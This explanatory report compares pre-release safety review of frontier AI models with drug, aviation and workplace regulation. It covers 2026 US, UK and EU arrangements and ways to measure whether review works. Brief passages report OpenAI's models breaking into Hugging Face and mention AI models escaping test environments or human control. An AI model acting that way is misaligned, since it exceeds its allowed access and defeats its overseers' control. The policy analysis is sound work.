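# Does safety review before release work? AI systems compared with medicines, aircraft and other regulated technologies

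## What is pre-release safety review, and who reviews AI systems today?

Pre-release safety review means examining a product for danger before anyone can buy or use it, and using the result to help decide whether, when or in what form to release it. Drug regulators read trial data before a new medicine reaches pharmacies. Aviation authorities check an airliner's design before it carries passengers. For drugs and medical devices, this is usually called pre-market review.

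Testing counts as a review only if the results can change whether, when or in what form the product is released. If a company would have launched the same product on the same day whatever its tests showed, it has done research, possibly good research, but not a review.

Most safety systems pair review with post-release monitoring, which means collecting evidence of harm once the product is in use and responding to it, if necessary by withdrawing the product. The better the monitoring works, the less the review has to catch. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) thousands of people have downloaded.

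The argument about AI is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people examine these models before release, but as of December 2026, developers do not need any authority's approval to release one in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. China comes closer to requiring approval. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. This process focuses heavily on political content.

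### The main forms of review

Approval is the strictest form of review. The maker may not sell the product until a public authority has judged the evidence and approved the product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new prescription drugs.

Clearance is a lighter form of permission, based on a product's similarity to one already on the market. A company with a new home blood-pressure monitor typically shows the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to an older monitor. The company does not have to show that the device makes anyone healthier.

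Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards, if at all. In the United States, for example, carmakers certify their own models against federal safety standards, and the road-safety agency later buys some from dealers and tests them.

Under delegation, a regulator still requires an official review but lets the maker's own staff carry out part of it. When an American manufacturer designs an airliner, some of the people who check the design for the Federal Aviation Administration are the manufacturer's employees.

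In third-party assessment, a body that is neither the maker nor the authority examines the product. The "UL" mark on a toaster, for example, means that a private testing company has examined the design. Finally, in voluntary testing, makers choose to submit their products. A motorcycle helmet company can send a helmet to the Snell Foundation, a private body with its own crash standard. If the helmet fails, the company can still sell it, provided it meets the federal standard.

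The Snell example is also third-party assessment. Overlaps like this are common because the labels describe different things. "Third-party" refers to who examines the product, "approval" to who decides whether it can be released, and "voluntary" to whether the maker can refuse the review. People who discuss AI often confuse these labels. For example, a developer can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model before launch even if those experts had no say over the launch.

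### Four ways a review can lower risk

The most obvious way safety review can prevent harm is by stopping dangerous products from being released. The review has to detect the danger and someone has to act on the finding, so the chance of success is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of action. If reviewers detect 80% of dangerous products, but a bad finding blocks release only one time in ten, review prevents 8% of dangerous releases. More sensitive tests could raise that figure to 10% at most.

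Pre-release review can also fail in two ways: it can approve a dangerous product (a false approval), or reject or delay a safe one (a false rejection). The victims of a false approval are often identifiable, but people harmed by a false rejection, such as patients who would have done better on a drug they could not yet get, mostly never find out. With a given test, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

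Developers may also fix their products before they submit them. A drug company that expects the regulator to ask about liver damage will look for it early and drop the worst compounds, so the reviewer never sees them. This could be the larger effect, but it is hard to observe. If a review rejects nothing, it may have deterred developers from submitting bad products, or it may simply approve everything. The effect depends on developers believing that a bad result would have consequences for them.

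Safety review also produces information. It requires somebody to run tests and record the results, which can be useful to doctors, customers, insurers, researchers or legislators even if the reviewer has no power to block a release. These groups can only use the results if they have access to them, so this benefit depends more on the rules for publishing results than on the rules for approving releases.

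The last effect of review is delay, which gives other people time to prepare even if the review changes nothing about the product. For most products, the delay is only a disadvantage. But for an AI model that is very good at breaking into computers, a month's head start lets defenders find and patch security holes before attackers have the same tool. The benefit depends on how much they patch in that month.

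### Developers and the government testing centres

The companies that build frontier models do most of the examination themselves. Before launching a model, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do (such as help with a cyberattack) or tends to do (such as deceive its users). It then usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outside groups often run some of the tests, on terms the developer sets.

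The developer also decides whether to release the model, and it sometimes decides to wait. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026. A day later, however, *The New York Times* published internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they show that OpenAI's leadership pushed for faster testing and passed over staff worries about security, months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The firm that examines the model also earns money from releasing it, and whether safety or revenue comes first depends on who takes part in the decision.

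Governments have built testing centres. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which the government receives major new models before and after their public release. The briefing notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for telling the public anything about the testing. CAISI can share its findings with a company, but the company does not have to act on them.

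The UK's AI Security Institute is in much the same position. The British government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers, so it tests the models that developers agree to share, often before launch, and publishes some of its findings. Labour took office in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the end of 2026 brought another set of pledges instead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a conference charity. They include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

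A few days before the signing, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI tools could escape human control, and called for global cooperation on governing the technology. His language was stronger than that of earlier British ministers, but his statement does not require developers to submit models for testing.

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a federal procedure for examining frontier models before release. The Federal Register published its text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

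Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, then decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the partners get the model before everyone else.

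Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would comply with the order. The period is counted back from the release to partners, and the order does not specify the time between that release and the public one. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. The NSA decides which models are covered. NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

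The main one of the four effects here is time for banks, hospitals and utilities to repair their systems while few people have the model. The government also gains information, but most of it stays classified.

Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which the government could use to stop a release. The clause doesn't limit the government's other powers, and in June 2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its model Claude Fable 5.

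The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also said that federal systems would become an attractive target if they held sensitive details about every advanced model. The voluntary framework was due on 1 August 2026, but the government has not published it, so outsiders cannot check how many of these gaps it closed or what agencies are supposed to do when a model alarms them.

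### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also describe the commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

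Each of the six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. Nobody announced a means of enforcement, as Duball noted. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the accord commits the companies to letting an auditor in.

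Deadlines followed in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

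The pledges set no date by which an auditor has to finish, so a company that hired one on December 31 and received the first report in 2029 would have kept its pledge. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan treats the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate.

The accord covers a company's controls, and auditing those is different from reviewing a model. The audit would become part of a model review if the company agreed to hold a release until the auditor was satisfied, but the accord contains no such promise. Proposals to place evaluators inside the companies would go further. Rugaber and colleagues also observed that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. The accord still has some value, because boards that receive bad audit reports in writing find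 it harder to claim later that they did not know about the problems. But it works through embarrassment and future liability, and so far there is little evidence on how much either affects when companies launch.

The same officials run a task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Such incident reporting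 is useful, but it is a form of monitoring, because the model is already running somewhere by the time there is an incident to report. The task force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

The United States has compulsory rules for frontier models at state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises the risk assessment and describes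 how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

California officials cannot block a model's release, but the state can punish a developer for breaking the framework it wrote and published, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers some reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

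The case for SB 53's approach rests on what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the grounds for them, while public bodies check the claims. Of the four effects, this approach relies on information, so it works only if someone checks the claims, and the study acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

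New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups all three states' laws under the same headings: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union has the strongest powers of any body described here. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw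 or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching in Europe, and the Commission mostly acts on models that are already on the market. The closest everyday comparison is with American cars, where the maker vouches for the product and the authority can test it later and order a recall. The threat of a recall could still change what developers do before launch, which is the second of the four effects, but it is too early to know whether it does because the enforcement powers are only four months old.

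The table sets the arrangements side by side. In every row except the last, the decision to release rests with the developer.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Compulsory? | Who can block release | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own evaluations | The developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | Partly, through state and EU law | The developer | A system card |
| CAISI agreements | US government scientists | No | The developer | Nothing required |
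| UK AI Security Institute | UK government researchers | No | The developer | Selected findings |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other federal agencies | No | The developer; the order creates no licensing power | Nothing: classified benchmark, unpublished framework |
| White House Accord | Internal safety team; hired auditor checks the controls | No | The developer | A roadmap for controls; audit reports go to a board committee |
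| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois similar) | The developer | Yes, mainly disclosure and incident reports | The developer; California can seek penalties | In California, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Yes | The developer at launch; the Commission can then restrict or withdraw | Little: most safety documents go to the Commission |

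### Bills before Congress

Several bills would change the American rows of that table, though not all in the same direction. The most developed in the House is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to the sponsors' summary, as relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (short technical reports similar to system cards), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would make outside audits a legal duty, which they are not under the accord. The summary lists no federal power to refuse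 a release.

A Senate draft that surfaced in September goes further. Its negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, so gaining the federal power to block models would mean losing SB 53. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported a day later that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing the leaders of Congress for a vote on their own AI bill. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

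None of these had become law by early December 2026. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump opposes federal legislation. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals out of date. The accord mentions perhaps turning its steps into "laws and regulations" over time. The more immediate obstacle is that the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that the Democrats lead.

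## How can anyone tell whether a safety review works?

Congress could pass any of these bills and still not know five years later whether the law had made AI safer. Reviewers can count the products they refused, but some refusals are mistakes, and no one can observe the harm that the correct ones prevented. Judging a review therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it.

### Why false rejections are hard to see

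A false approval leaves evidence, as when Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist then linked the drug to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) contrasts this case with the standard example of the opposite error, the delay in approving beta-blockers (heart drugs) in the United States. One critic estimated that delaying a single beta-blocker cost over 10,000 American lives a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible but not rigorous, and they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it.

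Drug makers know most about delays, but a critic of the FDA writing for the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, argues that they avoid complaining because they don't want to antagonise the agency or alarm investors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, also by critics of the agency, argues that false rejections don't correct themselves. The regulator will look again at an approved drug if it injures people, but a good drug that nobody can take produces no new data to prompt a second look.

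### A worked example

Suppose developers submit 100 products, of which 10 are dangerous. Review stops 80% of the dangerous products and mistakenly stops 10% of the 90 safe ones. Dangerous releases fall from 10 to 2, and the public loses 9 safe products. If D is the harm from one dangerous release and B is the benefit of one safe product, review prevents 8D of harm and loses 9B of benefit. It does more good than harm if D is more than 9/8 of B.

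That ignores the delay to the other 81 safe products. If each loses 5% of its benefit by arriving late, D has to be about 1.6 times B.

If the tests are worse, catching only 20% of dangerous products but still stopping 10% of safe ones, review blocks 2 dangerous products and the same 9 safe ones. D now has to be more than 4.5 times B, again before counting delay.

Developers who expect the good tests might fix 8 of the 10 dangerous products before submitting anything. Reviewers would then see 2 dangerous products and 98 safe ones. On average, they would stop 1.6 of the dangerous products and 9.8 of the safe ones.

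| | Products refused | Safe products refused | Dangerous products released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 80% detection | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| 20% detection | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 80% detection, after developers fix 8 products | 11.4 | 9.8 | 0.4 |

The bottom two rows have almost the same refusal rate, but twenty times as many dangerous products reach the public in the row with 20% detection. So the refusal rate is very weak evidence of whether a review works.

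The reviewers in the bottom row also look bad if judged only by their own decisions, because they stop six safe products for every dangerous one. But without review, the developers would have had less reason to fix their products. Compared with no review, the public avoids 9.6 dangerous releases and loses only 1.8 safe products, because the repaired products add to the number of safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of the repairs, review is worthwhile even if D is only a fifth of B.

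In Carpenter and Ting's mathematical model of a company and a regulator, the regulator can deter the company from submitting its worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

Regulators can choose the error rates that the example took as given. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass (the type I error rate). In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated, disease by disease, which rate would harm patients least. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper of the same title.

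They begin with a loss function, a formula that puts a cost on each outcome. The costs are to patients' health, not money:

- If the drug does not work but has side effects, the loss is n × c₁ during the trial, plus N × c₁ if the regulator approves it.
- If the drug works, the loss is γ × n × N × c₂ from the delay while the trial runs, plus N × c₂ if the regulator rejects it.

Here N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial (one half gets the drug, the other a placebo or the existing treatment). The harm of side effects per patient is c₁, and the severity of the disease is c₂. The constant γ, set at 0.00004, is the share of the disease's total burden that builds up for each extra patient the trial has to recruit. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected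 loss.

They took severity from American data on deaths and disability, on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. Side effects got a c₁ of 0.07 for every drug. The best pass mark, as a z-score (a standardised measure of how much better the treated patients did), is then

z = s/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/s

where s is the score that an effective drug would get on average. A useless drug scores 0 on average. If the two errors are equally costly, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark sits halfway between the useless drug and the effective one. The more severe the disease, the lower the pass mark. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is about ten times c₁, and the pass mark falls to 0.59, against the conventional 1.96.

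| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best type I error rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the working paper, the conventional 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. In the 2019 version, the optimal threshold is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

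The argument that people dying of an untreatable disease should accept a greater risk of a useless drug is convincing, but the exact numbers are much less reliable. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. The formula also counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from a wrongful rejection, as if the drug would have cured everyone, although the trials are designed around a small effect. This makes the recommended error rates more lenient. And because the model uses the same c₁ for every drug, it treats a drug that causes nausea the same as one that occasionally kills.

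The model also assumes that companies would submit the same drugs whatever the standard. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, criticise the 2019 paper for this. In their simplest example, a company knows that its drug is useless but can pay $10 million for a trial that it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to make $40 million. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every good one, and trials passed 80% of the good drugs, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

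Bates and colleagues then tried more realistic figures, with final-stage trials costing $50 million in total. If the FDA requires two successful trials, as it traditionally has, a company testing a placebo should expect to lose money even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the company's expected profit is $444 million. At the 27.9% error rate for pancreatic cancer, its expected profit is $229 million even if approval is worth only $1 billion.

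Real companies seldom know that a drug is useless. Bates and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay. They cite an earlier analysis by Tetenov, which found that error rates of up to 15% would still deter bluffing for an average drug. So regulators could probably relax the standard for the deadliest diseases, but by less than the loss function alone would justify.

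The FDA has not adopted the idea as its default. It has drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with prior estimates like the 50% above. But the first design approach in the draft is still to calibrate the trial to a type I error rate, as a statistician complains in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026). An AI regulator would find the method harder to use, because it has no equivalent of the disease statistics used to estimate c₁ and c₂.

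### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

If its assumptions hold, the decision analysis shows how strict a review should be, but measuring a review's actual effect takes data. Simply comparing accidents before and after the review began can be misleading. Levine (2012) explained why this is so for workplace inspections in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a House subcommittee.

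Inspectors often visit because of a recent accident. Injury rates tend to fall after a spike whether or not anyone inspects, so comparing rates before and after a visit makes inspections look more effective than they are. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones instead makes inspections look harmful, because the inspected workplaces were more dangerous to begin with.

Inspections also change the records. In the late 1980s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, because companies began writing down injuries they had left out before. California's SB 53 could have the same effect on AI incident records, since the first year a state requires reports will look worse than the year before.

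Members of a voluntary scheme can also have better safety records than other companies even if the scheme does nothing. Members of OSHA's voluntary safety programme have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a company needs a below-average rate to join. Levine imagines 100 average firms adopting the programme's methods and assumes the methods have no effect. Some firms' injury rates fall by chance and only those firms qualify, so the members appear to have improved. Similarly, if signatories of the White House Accord have fewer incidents than other developers, they may have been more careful before they signed.

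### Which research designs are better?

Random assignment is the best method, because the reviewed and unreviewed groups then differ only by chance before the review. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine and two colleagues compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not chosen. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. To avoid the record-keeping problem, the researchers counted compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs.

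A larger federal experiment gave a less clear result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, among 13,251 workplaces, those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, while inspectors visited 24% of those not chosen within three years, so the difference between the two groups was smaller than intended. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later reported 9% fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Both figures suggest that inspections reduce injuries, but the 3% deserves more weight as a test of whether the programme worked, because the researchers had specified that analysis in advance.

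Researchers can also randomise regulation. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023) grouped 1,348 Kenyan health facilities into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get inspections backed by warnings and closures. They randomised whole markets because closing one clinic sends its patients to another. Compliance with a patient-safety checklist rose by 0.49 standard deviations, a substantial improvement. But checklist compliance is a surrogate measure, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. The researchers had no data on whether fewer patients died or caught infections.

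All these trials studied places that were already operating, so they are only indirect evidence about pre-release review. They also miss most of the effect of deterrence. The uninspected firms in California knew an inspector might come, and any precautions they took for that reason made them more like the inspected firms. In the worked example, a trial like this would measure little of the benefit from the 8 products that developers fixed.

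The next best design compares the same product under two sets of rules, such as a medical device sold in Europe under lighter rules than in the United States. Keeping the product the same removes much of the uncertainty, but companies choose where to launch first, and doctors, patients and record-keeping differ between countries.

Changes in rules or deadlines usually come third. If a law gives drug reviewers a fixed number of months, researchers can check whether drugs approved in a rush at the deadline turn out worse. But other things often change at the same time. A rule with a sharp numerical cutoff can be better than a comparison between countries. Perry Singleton, an economist at Syracuse University, and a co-author studied an OSHA programme that used an injury-rate cutoff to select workplaces for inspection. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly identical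 apart from the inspections.

### Which designs could work for AI?

Frontier developers release too few models for a useful randomised trial, and few governments would exempt half of them from testing to create a control group. There are more opportunities for trials below the frontier. A platform that hosts thousands of modified models could pick some at random for a safety check before listing them, then compare complaints about the checked and unchecked models. As in Kenya, it would have to track where users went when it blocked a model.

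In a cheaper experiment, researchers could plant known flaws in some models, mix these with ordinary models and count how many of the planted flaws the reviewers found. This would directly estimate the detection rate, but it would not show whether anyone acts on the findings or whether developers behave better because they expect a review. The planted flaws would also have to resemble naturally occurring ones.

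When a developer launches an AI system in the United States months before Europe, researchers can compare the two regimes. The comparison could work for local harms, such as bad medical advice to users. It would fail for cyberattacks, because someone with access to the American version can use it to attack a European hospital.

It is hard to test whether review works by comparing models just above and below the computing thresholds in Californian and EU law, because few models fall near either threshold and a developer can train a slightly smaller model to stay under it. The testing period in Executive Order 14409 will vary from nothing to 30 days, but developers choose whether to take part. Careful developers may offer more time, so, as with OSHA's volunteers, better results could reflect the developers' care rather than the testing.

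### Why rare catastrophes defeat all of these designs

Suppose one release in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe without review, and review halves that to one in 2,000. A randomised trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 47,000 releases in each group, and dozens of those releases would cause catastrophes. The weaker designs need at least as many events and add their own biases. Products would also be very different by the time anyone had collected the data.

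A clean record is weak evidence of safety when there have been few releases. If 30 frontier models are released without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The worked example also changes when dangerous products are rare. If one product in 1,000 is dangerous, and review catches 80% of dangerous products but wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, it stops about 125 safe products for each dangerous one. Before counting deterrence or delay, review then does more good than harm only if a dangerous release does more than 125 times as much harm as a safe product does good. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not of a chatbot that sometimes gives poor legal advice.

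Researchers can still study the steps that lead to a catastrophe, because these happen often enough to count. They can measure how often reviewers miss planted flaws, models escape their test environments and companies launch despite a bad result. But these are surrogate measures, like the Kenyan checklist, and a review could improve all of them without affecting whatever eventually causes a catastrophe.

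## Has review before sale made medicines safer?

Medicines are one of the best places to look for evidence that review works, because serious side effects are common enough to count and the United States has required some kind of pre-market review since 1938. Nobody has randomised drug approval, so researchers rely on historical comparisons and on what happened to drugs after the FDA allowed them on the market. They have good evidence that review keeps useless drugs off the market, but the evidence on dangerous drugs is more mixed.

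### From the laboratory to the label

A company first tests a new compound in cells and animals, partly to find out which doses are poisonous. About a third of the compounds that start toxicity testing are never tested in people, according to industry figures in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. Before the first human trial, the company sends its results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object.

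Phase I trials give rising doses of a drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see how much they can tolerate. Phase II trials give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients, to see whether it seems to help and at what dose. Phase III trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

The company then applies for approval. FDA staff have 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing. Doctors, statisticians and chemists go through the data, often redoing the company's analysis, and inspectors may visit the factory. The FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong. An approved drug has a label that sets out its approved uses, doses and warnings. The company may advertise the drug only for those uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others.

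Most drugs fail long before the FDA makes its decision. The table follows 10,000 imaginary drugs from the start of Phase I, using success rates for 2014–2023 from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis by Norstella, a company that sells data to the drug industry.

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs that fail | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 5,300 | 4,700 |
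| Phase II | 28% | 3,384 | 1,316 |
| Phase III | 55% | 592 | 724 |
| Regulator's decision | 92% | 58 | 666 |

Other studies give different rates. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used trial records for more than 21,000 compounds and put the overall success rate at about 14%, twice Norstella's figure. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 25 earlier publications and found that about 90% of drugs failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s.

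Drugs usually fail for biological reasons. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to causes such as side effects, lack of benefit or the way the body absorbs the drug. Several of these researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing or companies that sell alternatives, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict human results badly. But they counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which if anything makes the 77% too low. In late trials, drugs fail mainly because they don't work. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 drugs that had reached Phase III, in which 54% failed, more than half of them for lack of efficacy.

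The FDA itself refuses only 58 of the 9,334 drugs that fail, but companies run Phase III trials largely because it requires them. Without that requirement, some companies would still drop a useless drug to save the cost of launching it. The best evidence on how many would launch one anyway comes from the period when American companies could sell a drug without showing that it worked.

### Two disasters and two laws

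In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was toxic. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

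Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling without the explicit approval required today.

The thalidomide disaster led to the second law. Companies sold thalidomide in dozens of countries from 1957 as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the American application in 1960, kept sending it back for more data. She was initially concerned about poor safety evidence rather than birth defects, and then she read a British report of nerve damage. While she and the company argued, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that the drug caused birth defects.

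Thalidomide is probably the most famous success of pre-market review, which worked mainly through delay. Kelsey's questions kept the drug off the American market until its effects on patients in other countries had revealed the danger. If every country had waited, the drug might have reached all of them with the danger still undiscovered, because companies did not routinely test for birth defects. The protection was also incomplete, since the American company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigational" drug.

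The 1938 law had kept thalidomide off the US market, but Congress used the public alarm to pass a stricter one, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise expert panels to review them. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051, almost a third, not effective. "Not effective" meant that the company had no adequate evidence of benefit, so a few of these products may have worked. The count also gives little-used products the same weight as bestsellers. Even so, companies had been selling hundreds of medicines, some for decades, without adequate evidence that they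 worked.

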